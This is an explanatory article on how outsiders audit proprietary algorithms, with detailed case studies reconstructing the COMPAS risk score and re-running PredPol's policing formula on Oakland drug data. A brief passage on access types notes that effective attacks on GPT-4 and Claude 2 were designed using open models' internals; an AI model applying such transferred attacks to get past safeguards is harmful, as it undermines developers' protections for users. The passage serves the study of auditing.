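# Independent replication and public critique of commercial AI models as a means of accountability

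## How outsiders examine a model they cannot open

Outsiders oversee commercial AI models through independent replication and public critique. Academics, journalists, campaigners and sometimes customers test a company's model, or rebuild all or part of it, and publish the harms they find so that the company has to answer for them. A commercial model, also called a proprietary model, is one whose owner keeps its inner workings wholly or partly secret. Those workings include the code, the training data and the weights, which are the numbers that a computer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds to any input.

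The practice is older than current AI. In 1960 American Airlines launched SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents later used to book flights on many airlines. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts that employees learned that users tended to choose the first flight listed. Travel agents and rival airlines then noticed, from the screen display and without access to the code, that the first flight was often an American one that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that it had built the system to favour its own flights, and in 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required reservation systems to give their sorting criteria to anyone who asked.

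### Why companies keep models secret, and why outsiders check them

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" as reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware, training method and data. Sandvig and colleagues add that spammers can exploit a ranking formula once they know it. Reddit, a discussion site that published most of its code, withheld the part that protected its voting from spam bots. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, suggest that companies may also resist close inspection because it could expose poor performance or careless risk management, and lead to reputational harm or legal liability.

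AI developers have probably become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) scored large developers on how much they disclose and found that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added questions and companies, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and what happens once people use the models.

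A company that checks its own product, or hires someone to do it, has a conflict of interest. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) collect evidence from older kinds of inspection, including a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool than when the inspected firm paid them. They also point out that internal checks tend to serve customers and regulators. For example, the customer for a policing tool is a police force, and the people whom the police stop have no say in what the vendor tests.

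Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some secrets are legitimate. Companies sometimes let chosen assessors see confidential material, but usually under private contracts that leave the developer with substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Most outside assessment still relies on public information and products that anyone can use.

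### What each kind of access can reveal

Black-box access lets outsiders only send inputs to a model and see its outputs, often through an API, an interface that other software can use. White-box access lets them inspect the model's internals, such as its weights and code.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chatbot that may flatter its users. To find out whether it changes its answers to suit a user's politics, a tester with black-box access can ask the same questions repeatedly, posing sometimes as a conservative and sometimes as a liberal, and compare the replies. The fault exists if the replies shift to match the user's supposed politics. But a tester who sees no shift knows only that the fault did not appear with those questions, because no finite list of questions covers everything users might type.

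White-box access allows a different test, in which the tester records the model's internal activity as it processes each message and trains a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from that activity. If the classifier cannot tell conservatives from liberals, the model probably does not encode the difference, which is stronger evidence that it will not pander to users' politics. If the classifier can tell them apart, the result is less informative, because a model may encode a user's politics without this affecting its answers. Casper and colleagues also concede that methods for reading a model's internals remain imperfect.

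Outsiders can also be given intermediate kinds of access. Grey-box access exposes some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Casper and colleagues introduce the term "outside-the-box" access for access to the training data, documentation and results of internal tests. In the flattery example, such records might show that the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training preferred agreeable ones, a cause that outsiders could only suspect from questioning the chatbot.

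Even full access to a system's code may not show how it behaves. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, considers a code audit useful for learning a system's objective. But Sandvig and colleagues argue that harmful discrimination may come from the combination of a formula and its data, in which case no single line of code contains it. Expert programmers publicly disagreed about what Reddit's published ranking code did, and some ran data through it to see the results.

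### Five methods, and the inference behind each

An audit is a systematic test of a model against a stated standard. Outsiders can examine a model most directly by auditing the product itself. Audits descend from studies of housing discrimination that US government economists ran in the 1970s, and from experiments in which researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. Because only the name differed, a difference in replies pointed to discrimination. Sandvig and colleagues describe the online equivalents, in which researchers send queries by script, create artificial users or pay real people to act as testers. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used scripted queries to find that Netflix sorted its films into 76,897 micro-genres. Some of these designs carry legal risk, and all assume that the test inputs resemble what real users send and that the version tested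 is the one people use.

External validation measures a model's accuracy on data that its developer did not supply, usually where the model is in use. A hospital, for example, can compare a model's past predictions with what later happened to its patients, without knowing how the model works. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* describes the aim as showing whether performance carries over to other hospitals or countries. Performance is often worse elsewhere. All six models in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* did somewhat worse on independent data, and one fracture detector trained on younger patients produced many more false alarms among older ones. Results from one site apply to others only if their patients and record-keeping are similar, and a small or unrepresentative sample can mislead as badly as the developer's own figures. Riley,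 Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, therefore assess the quality of the dataset before accuracy and clinical usefulness.

When a company publishes scores but hides the formula, outsiders can try to reconstruct it. They gather many cases where they know both the score and the facts about the person or product, then look for a formula that reproduces the scores. Researchers have done this with COMPAS, a criminal risk score. The method assumes a formula that fits the scores is the one the company uses, but several formulas may fit equally well. For example, if young borrowers miss more payments, a lender's score that depends on missed payments can look like one that depends on age. Company documentation helps rule out some of these formulas.

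Occasionally a company's researchers publish an algorithm in a journal. Outsiders can then run it on data of their choosing, as Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2018) describe for the policing tool PredPol in *How to (partially) evaluate automated decision systems*. But outsiders cannot be sure that the product still follows the published version with similar settings, or that customers feed it similar data.

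The least direct method is to study a replica, a separate model or dataset that outsiders build to resemble the secret one from whatever the company has disclosed. They have white-box access to the replica but not to the original, so their conclusions about the original depend on the two behaving alike in the respect studied. A replica may match the original's general ability and still differ in, say, how often it repeats private information from its training data.

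The risk of that inference depends on what the two have in common. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) mentions an audit of the exam-monitoring company Proctorio that examined OpenCV, the open-source software its product runs on. Drawing conclusions about a product from software it runs on is much less risky than drawing them about one company's chatbot from an unrelated open one. Researchers can also test a finding on the product itself. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from work on open models. Attackers used the internals of those models to design inputs that also defeated the commercial ones. This kind of check may not be available for findings about training data.

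### Three measures of accuracy

Disputes between companies and their critics are often about which measure of accuracy to use. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 100 patients for infection risk, and the hospital flags everyone with a high score.

| Score | Fell ill | Stayed well | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High (flagged) | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Medium | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Low | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

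The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the model flags. The model flagged 8 of the 80 patients who stayed well, so the rate is 10%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the predicted outcome. The model flagged 20 patients and 12 of them had the outcome, so the value is 60%.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Pairing each of the 20 ill patients with each of the 80 well ones makes 1,600 pairs. The ill patient has the higher score in 1,056 of them and the two tie in 384. Counting each tie as half gives 1,248 out of 1,600, or 0.78.

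Some of these numbers can change while others stay the same. If the hospital flags medium scores as well, it catches 16 of the 20 ill patients instead of 12, but the false positive rate rises to 40% and positive predictive value falls to 33%. AUROC stays at 0.78 because the ranking has not changed. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the illness is. In a ward where 50 of 100 patients fall ill, a model that still catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest has a positive predictive value of 86%. A vendor and a critic can therefore both quote correct figures and disagree about whether a model is any good, and Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik warn that the choice of measure can hide bias.

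Models typically score lower on outside data. In *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 when researchers tested the models on new patients. More than two-thirds of the studies had no external validation. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a broader review, found external or multicentre validation in only 15 of its core records (5.5%).

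### From finding to response

Outside critics usually cannot order a company to change its model, so they rely on other people to put pressure on it. Birhane and colleagues divide the critic's role into discovering a harm, stating the standard the model ought to meet, measuring the model against it, and telling those who can act. Once the finding is public, customers may threaten to leave, rivals may advertise a better result, or a regulator may open an inquiry. After the company responds, outsiders repeat the audit to see whether the product changed.

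Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, along with selected work from outside academia, and concluded that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted. Academics rarely accompanied their findings with demands for concrete change. The most observable changes tended to follow when a study publicly named its target and journalists, activists or regulators took it up. Journalists' own audits had the most impact of any group's, but this ranking may partly reflect the fact that news organisations document their effects and academics often do not.

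Publicity does not reliably improve conduct. Raji and colleagues cite one study in which food businesses complied better once inspection results became public, and others that found similar schemes ineffective. A company may also dispute the method, ignore the finding or use it in advertising. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, claimed perfect accuracy under a test method that it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while legal actions over how it had gathered its face data continued. Promises also need checking, as recurring audits showed when they found that Facebook's job and housing advertisements still discriminated against minority users after the company had said this would stop.

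### Four tests of whether critique caused a change

A company that alters its product after a critical study may have planned to do so anyway. Four tests help to separate the cases.

A critique can only have caused a change that came after the company learned of the finding, which may be before publication if the researchers warned it privately. Sandvig and colleagues describe a 2010 investigation that found Google always listed its own service, Google Health, first in results for health-related keywords. Google stopped placing its own services first after the practice received publicity. That order is consistent with the publicity having caused the change, but companies revise their products so often that some update will follow almost any critique.

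Researchers can estimate the effect of a public critique by comparing the companies it named with similar companies it did not. If both groups' products improved equally over the same period, general technical progress is the more likely cause. This comparison requires measurements of both groups before and after the critique, which researchers seldom have. It can also understate the critique's effect, because unnamed companies may read the news and quietly fix their own products.

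Outsiders need to re-test a model themselves rather than rely on the company's figures, because the company can choose settings that flatter the product. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer that knows the test can also adjust its model's answers to those particular cases without fixing the underlying flaw, so a good re-test adds new cases. One re-test may not be enough. Raji and colleagues cite research on 205 English hospitals where patients noticed more cleanliness during inspection periods, and Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

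Outside critique is a convincing explanation for a change at a company only if no other explanation is better. A lawsuit, a new law, the loss of a large customer or a planned replacement might also account for the change. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and later stopped using facial analysis. Birhane and colleagues note that it announced its changes only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission, so the audit alone would be a poor explanation. But the complaint was itself outside critique, and critique can take effect through pressure from a regulator. That pressure is a rival explanation only if the regulator would have acted without the critics' work, which its filings and public statements may help to establish.

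## COMPAS: reconstructing a secret criminal risk score

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is American software that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, sells it to courts, jails, prisons and probation departments. The software takes 137 answers, some from the defendant and some from criminal records, and produces several scores from 1 to 10. Outsiders have mostly studied the general score, which covers any new offence, and the violent score. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

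In 2016 Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial, while Wisconsin used them at every step from sentencing to parole. *Machine Bias*, an investigation published that year by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica, describes the case of Paul Zilly, who stole a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. His lawyer had agreed to a plea deal after the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. The judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, overturned the deal and imposed two years in state prison. Tim Brennan, a co-founder of Northpointe, later testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without the score.

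Shortly before ProPublica's investigation appeared, Northpointe gave the reporters the basics of its formula but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019), one of the company's manuals for users, gives the general form of the violent score but not the weight of each input. The questionnaire does not ask about race, but it does ask whether a parent ever went to prison and how hard it is to find a well-paid job. Brennan told ProPublica that a score without items that can correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, would be less accurate.

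### ProPublica's test in Broward County

The reporters chose Broward County because it was a large user of COMPAS and Florida has strong open-records laws. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They then matched these people to public criminal records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases and found errors in 3.75%. The reporters counted people as reoffending if they were booked into jail for a new offence within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

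They had two full years of records for 7,214 people. The table gives their counts for Black and white defendants, treating a medium or high general score as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
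| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (reoffenders not flagged) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. It had also rated white defendants who did reoffend as lower risk more often than Black defendants who did.

ProPublica also ran a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor shifts the odds of an outcome, in this case a medium or high score, while the others stay fixed. After adjusting for age, sex, previous offences, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending, the reporters calculated that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to receive a higher general score and 77% more likely to receive a higher score for violent reoffending.

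The scores were also less accurate than Northpointe had reported. The reporters used a measure close to AUROC that accounts for when people reoffend, and got 0.64 for the three risk levels and 0.66 for the ten-point score. Northpointe's study had found 0.68 and cited 0.70 as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy.

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique, objecting that the reporters had ignored the base rate, the share of each group that reoffends. It preferred to measure errors among the people COMPAS had flagged. On the reporters' own counts, the score was wrong for 37% of the Black defendants it flagged and 41% of the white defendants it flagged. Northpointe also argued that COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well in both groups. Criminologists joined the dispute, including Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who wrote a rejoinder to the investigation titled *False Positives,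 False Negatives, and False Analyses*.

Some of the company's objections made little difference to ProPublica's findings. Northpointe complained that counting medium scores as flags had inflated the false positive rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reported that when only high scores were counted, the false positive rate for Black defendants was three times the rate for white defendants, a wider ratio than before. ProPublica conceded one data error, which affected four of 10,985 people.

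### Why both sides' figures could be true

The two sides were measuring different things, and simple arithmetic ties the measures together. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the positive predictive value and FNR the false negative rate. In a group of *N* people, the model correctly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR). For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people who did not reoffend gives the rate:

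False positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Across all defendants in Broward County, COMPAS flagged 2,035 of the 3,251 who reoffended, or 63%. It also flagged 1,282 people who did not reoffend, so its positive predictive value was 61%. Suppose both percentages had been the same for Black and white defendants. Each group's false positive rate would then be the product of three numbers: the ratio of people who reoffended to people who did not, the ratio of false positives to true positives (1,282 ÷ 2,035, or about 0.63), and the share of reoffenders flagged (also 0.63). For Black defendants, the first ratio is 1,901 ÷ 1,795, or about 1.06, which gives a false positive rate of 42%. For white defendants, it is 966 ÷ 1,488, or about 0.65, which gives a rate of 26%.

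A score that was equally reliable for both groups by Northpointe's measure would therefore still have wrongly flagged a far larger share of Black than white defendants who did not reoffend. The difference in base rates alone could account for about 16 points of the 21-percentage-point gap between the groups' actual false positive rates. When base rates differ, no imperfect score can have the same positive predictive value, false negative rate and false positive rate in both groups.

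Arithmetic alone cannot determine which measure matters more. A judge who reads a high score wants to know how often such scores are right, while a defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged. The base rates are also open to question because they count arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% is due to policing.

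ProPublica replied that it had taken base rates into account in two ways. The first was the likelihood ratio, the share of reoffenders given a higher score divided by the share of other defendants given one, which was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. The reporters inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score. But by their own counts, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants with higher scores. The ratio measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending from the group's starting odds, which were lower for white defendants. The second was the regression, which depends on how well the reporters had adjusted for everything else that goes into a score.

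### Matching the accuracy of COMPAS with two facts

In a study published in *Science Advances* in January 2018, the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked whether COMPAS needed its long questionnaire. Using the Broward data, they found that a simple model with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS.

In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that Dressel and Farid had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. Most of the questions assess a person's needs, such as treatment, and the company said the risk assessment uses six inputs. The number depends on what counts as an input. The published formula for the violence score has five, but three of those are totals that together draw on 26 questions.

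The company also suspected that the two researchers had tested their model on the same data they used to develop it, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is. The concern is reasonable, since a model fitted to Broward County has an advantage there over one designed for use across the country. But Northpointe did not dispute that the two models were about equally accurate, and even cited the finding as further confirmation that COMPAS predicts well.

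Dressel and Farid's result is evidence about whether COMPAS is worth its complexity, but it reveals much less about the secret formula, because two models can be equally accurate while being right about different people. To learn how COMPAS treats a particular defendant, outsiders had to build models that imitate its scores.

### A transparent imitation

In *Distill-and-Compare* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues trained a model to reproduce COMPAS's scores, a technique called distillation that developers have since used to imitate language models. They could not feed new cases into COMPAS, so they used the scores ProPublica had published.

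Tan and colleagues trained two models on the same defendants. The mimic model learned to predict each person's COMPAS score from facts such as age, race, sex and previous offences. The outcome model learned to predict from the same facts whether the person reoffended. Both models were additive, meaning that each prediction is the sum of separate contributions from each fact. The researchers could therefore draw the contribution of age, for example, as a curve in each model and compare the two. Where the curves differ, COMPAS may be treating that fact in a way that actual reoffending does not justify.

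They first tried the method on formulas they knew something about. One was a score for predicting which people stopped by New York police were carrying a weapon. It gave 3 points for one observation and 1 point for each of two others. The mimic model recovered those weights and gave every other fact a weight of zero. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police had released 16 facts about each person and stated that the score used only eight. The mimic model gave importance only to those eight.

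The mimic and outcome models agreed closely on the effect of previous offences but disagreed on race. The mimic model rated Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than their later arrests warranted. It also overestimated women's risk and underestimated men's. It predicted low scores for defendants aged 18 and 19, although the outcome model put them among the most likely to reoffend.

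These findings depend on how closely the mimic model reproduced COMPAS scores, and it reproduced them poorly. Its typical error was about 2 points on the ten-point scale, and a more complex type of model did no better. When Tan and colleagues added 3,000 more people to the training data, the error fell only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a shortage of data was probably not the main problem.

The researchers suspected that the data lacked facts that COMPAS uses, so they tested for this. If COMPAS adds points for drug use, drug users do reoffend more often, and the data contain nothing about drugs, then the mimic model will predict too low a score for drug users and the outcome model will predict too little reoffending for them. The two models' errors will therefore tend to rise and fall together. The correlation between the errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the three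 other scores in the study. The correlation for COMPAS is weak, but it suggests that at least one important input was missing. The test cannot identify that input, and it would miss any input that affects the score without helping to predict reoffending.

### Isolating the effect of age

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to recover one part of the formula at a time. They studied the raw score, the unrounded number that Northpointe converts to the 1-to-10 scale by comparison with a local population. Northpointe's guide gives this equation for the violent score, where each *w* is an undisclosed weight that may differ from the others:

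Violent score = (age × −*w*) + (age at first arrest × −*w*) + (history of violence × *w*) + (vocation and education × *w*) + (history of noncompliance × *w*)

The last three inputs are subscales, which Northpointe calculates from groups of questions. Only the two age terms can lower the score. For people whose first arrest is the current one, age at first arrest is the same as current age. If they also have the lowest possible result on every subscale, their scores differ only because of age. If the equation were correct, these people would form a straight line along the lower edge of a plot of raw score against age. In the Broward data, the lower edge was curved for both the violent and the general scores.

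To turn that edge into an estimate of what age contributes, Rudin and colleagues made four assumptions:

1. At most ages, the data include at least one person whose first arrest is the current one and who has the lowest result on every subscale.
2. The raw score is a sum of separate contributions, one from each input.
3. No input other than age and age at first arrest can lower the score.
4. At any given age, the lowest score belongs to someone whose first arrest came at that age and whose subscales add nothing.

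If all four hold, the lowest score at each age is the contribution of age itself. Rudin and colleagues removed fewer than ten people whose recorded ages looked wrong, then fitted connected straight lines to the edge. For the general score, they used 100 people and obtained this function:

| Age | Contribution to the raw general score |
|---|---|
| Up to 33.27 | −0.056 × age − 0.181 |
| 33.27 to 49.82 | −0.033 × age − 0.961 |
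| 49.82 and over | −0.021 × age − 1.534 |

The function gives −1.30 at age 20 and −2.28 at age 40, so a 20-year-old would have a raw score almost one point higher than an otherwise identical 40-year-old. Each extra year lowers the score by more than twice as much before age 33 as after 50. The violent score's decline slows more sharply, from 0.205 a year before about age 22 to 0.026 a year after about 48.

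Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the contribution of age and found that criminal history explained surprisingly little of what was left. Adding race to their models barely improved the predictions. In the simplest model of the general score, for example, the typical error fell from 0.573 to 0.562. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

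That conclusion is less secure than the finding about age. When the remaining scatter is large, accounting for even a consistent difference between groups reduces the typical error only slightly. By a rough calculation, a gap of about 0.2 points between two groups of equal size would produce the fall from 0.573 to 0.562. On the fitted function, four years of age makes the same difference to the score of a defendant in their twenties. Such a gap would not mean that the formula contains race, because it could come from questions about work or drugs that are missing from the data.

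### How missing inputs can mislead

The regression behind the 45% figure sorted defendants into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. It therefore treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age, although age contributes −1.64 at 26 and −2.41 at 44 in Rudin and colleagues' function. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants in the data and 33 for white defendants. If Black defendants were also younger within each age group, the regression would have attributed to race some of the difference that age produced.

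The second problem was missing data, which finer age groups would not have solved. The Broward data don't include the 12 questions behind the vocation and education subscale, which is used in both scores, or the 10 behind the substance abuse subscale, which is used in the general score. Suppose COMPAS adds points for unemployment and Black defendants were more often unemployed. A regression without employment data would then show an effect of race, even though the formula never uses race. Many people would still consider the higher scores for Black defendants unfair, but the remedy would be to reconsider the employment questions, and the regression could not have shown that.

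Tan and colleagues let the effect of age follow any curve, but they were also missing those inputs. Their mimic model fits all its curves to reproduce the scores as closely as possible, so the curve for age also includes the effect of any missing answer that varies with age. If fewer teenagers than older defendants have drug problems, for instance, the model will lower its age curve for teenagers to make up for the missing drug questions. This could explain why the mimic model predicted low scores at 18 and 19, while in Rudin and colleagues' reconstruction age adds the most to the scores of the youngest defendants.

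The lower-edge method avoids this difficulty by using people whose missing answers are assumed to add nothing to their scores. This is the first of the four assumptions, and Rudin and colleagues could check it only for the subscales they had data on. It is least certain for the vocation and education subscale. Few 18-year-olds have a settled job or a completed education, so perhaps even the lowest-scoring teenagers had some points there. The lower edge would then be too high for young people, and a formula that was linear in age could look curved, a possibility only Northpointe could rule out.

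The criticism of the regression does not affect the counts in the earlier table, which required no assumptions about the formula. Rudin and colleagues instead disputed how to interpret those counts. They tested a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. They argued that if such a gap makes a score unfair, a rule based only on age is unfair too, and that anyone who accepts the use of age has to explain why the same kind of gap counts against COMPAS. But the gap for COMPAS was about twice as large, and Rudin and colleagues suggested, without showing it, that criminal history and other factors might account for the rest.

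### Northpointe's reply

The journal that published the reconstruction invited Northpointe to respond, and Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza did so for the company. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and answer their main points in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*.

Jackson and Mendoza objected that the equation in the guide was "a clearly informal description" written for practitioners, and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues responded that a reader could hardly be blamed for taking an equation literally. They also noted that the objection seemed to support them, because a transformation of age would produce a curve. Northpointe did not publish the transformation, so the fitted function remains an estimate.

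Northpointe raised two technical objections. It pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the reconstruction had counted charges. Rudin and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with arrests and saw a somewhat clearer pattern in the effect of criminal history. This correction improved the reconstruction and weakened their earlier finding that criminal history hardly mattered. Northpointe also noted that the models meant to exclude age still included age at first arrest, which is correlated with age. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and found none.

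On secrecy, Northpointe argued that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to the variables, logic and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues replied that the person being scored does not. They had earlier described Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was refused parole and then noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form. He could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. They had also found people with long records and very low scores, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges who received the lowest possible score for violent recidivism. They suspected data-entry errors but could not check.

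Northpointe described COMPAS as a fairly ordinary statistical model with a small number of transformed inputs. Rudin and colleagues asked why, in that case, anyone needed a secret version. They gave an example of a complete model, short enough for a judge to memorise, that predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. They did not recommend using it, but argued that such simple rules predict about as well as COMPAS and that anyone can see their flaws.

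Rudin and colleagues acknowledged that they could find the flaws in ProPublica's analysis only because the reporters had published their data and code.

### What changed

The critics had little visible effect on the formula. Massive Science, an online science magazine, reported that equivant had not publicly changed how it computes its scores. The company has since introduced a newer assessment, the COMPAS-R Core. Its *Behind-the-Scenes* attributes the many updates to COMPAS since 1996 to advances in method and changes in what agencies require. Agencies may have asked for changes because of the criticism, but this account does not establish that. Outsiders would have to re-test the new version to learn whether its error rates differ from those in Broward County.

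Northpointe became slightly more open about COMPAS. It outlined its formula to reporters who were about to publish, gave the number of inputs in reply to Dressel and Farid, and, in reply to the reconstruction, acknowledged that variables might be transformed. Outside critique is the obvious cause, given the timing and content of these statements. By 2020 the company was also trying to make its model public under a patent, which Rudin and colleagues welcomed as a big change.

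The leading court case began in August 2013, when a Wisconsin judge cited a high COMPAS score in sentencing Eric Loomis to eight years and six months in prison. Loomis faced charges of driving a stolen vehicle and fleeing from police. He argued that using a secret score violated his right to due process. The state supreme court had already heard arguments when ProPublica published its investigation in May 2016.

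The court rejected Loomis's claim later that year, reasoning that the score was only advisory and judges could disregard it. But it required any presentence report containing a COMPAS score to warn the judge in writing, among other things, that the company has cited COMPAS's proprietary nature to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors. Rudin and colleagues quote the legal scholar Brandon Garrett, who found the court's reasoning ironic because the judge who may disregard the score understands it no better than the defence does.

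Other agencies kept using COMPAS. In March 2017, ten months after the investigation, the Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* gave staff instructions for including the scores in reports to sentencing judges. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 study, covers four years of the tool's use at a county jail in New Mexico. Jackson and Mendoza carried out the jail's previous validation in 2020.

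## PredPol: re-running a published policing algorithm

PredPol was American software that advised police officers where to patrol. For each shift, it mapped boxes about 500 feet square, roughly a city block, where it predicted burglary, car theft or other chosen crimes were most likely. The company told officers to "get in the box" when they had free time, on the theory that a visible patrol deters crime. The software grew out of research at the University of California, Los Angeles, and came out in 2011. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021.

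PredPol's founders published their algorithm, so outsiders could run it on any city's crime records. Critics of COMPAS, by contrast, had to infer a secret formula. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015) describes PredPol's algorithm. Two of the paper's seven authors, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded the company.

### The founders' formula

The formula adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. It divides the city into boxes 150 metres square and estimates a crime rate for each:

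Rate at time *t* = *μ* + the sum, over all earlier crimes in the box, of *θ* × *ω* × e^(−*ω* × days since that crime)

The background rate, *μ*, reflects how much crime the police recorded in the box over the past 365 days. Each recorded crime also adds a temporary boost, because one burglary or car theft often precedes another in the same place. *θ* is the average number of further crimes each crime triggers, and *ω* sets how quickly the boost fades. The software re-estimates these numbers every day.

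In an invented example, a box has a background rate of 0.03 crimes a day, or about 11 a year, *θ* is 0.2 and *ω* is 0.5. A burglary immediately adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the rate, and the boost then shrinks by 39% a day. One burglary happens on day 0 and another on day 2, just after that day's forecast.

| Day | Background | Boost | Predicted crimes per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.091 |
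| 2 | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.083 | 0.113 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

In the founders' trials, the software ranked all the boxes in a police division and gave officers the top 20. A busier box with a background rate of 0.07 and no recent crime would rank below this one on days 1, 3 and 4, and above it on days 2 and 5. On real lists for the Southwest Division of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), 97% of the boxes reappeared the next day and 62% were still there 30 days later, which suggests that the background rate largely determined the list.

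Mohler and colleagues compared the software with police analysts who placed the same number of boxes by hand. On days when officers did not have the software's maps, its boxes in Southwest contained 4.7% of the target crimes. The analyst's boxes contained 2.1% on comparable days, and random boxes would have contained about 1%. In two districts of Kent, England, the software's boxes contained 9.8% and 6.8% of crimes, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst's.

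### Running the formula on Oakland's drug records

These trials measured success by crimes in police records. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac asked what the formula would do if those records misrepresented where crime happens. They chose to study illegal drug use because a large national health survey covers it, which gave them evidence from outside the police.

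They began with a synthetic population of Oakland, California, a set of imaginary residents who match the census in age, sex, race, income and home location. As the mathematician Ursula Whitcher explains in *Quantifying Injustice*, they used the survey to estimate how likely a person with each profile was to have used illegal drugs in the past year, then randomly marked residents as users or non-users according to those probabilities. This method assumes that people in Oakland use drugs at the same rates as similar people elsewhere.

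The resulting map showed a fairly even rate of drug use across the city. In police records for 2010, however, drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents, where they were about 200 times as common as elsewhere.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records to produce a forecast for every day of 2011, and counted how often it flagged each square of the city. It mostly flagged the places where police had already recorded the most drug crime. If police had followed the forecasts, Black residents would have been targeted at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups. Low-income households would also have been targeted disproportionately.

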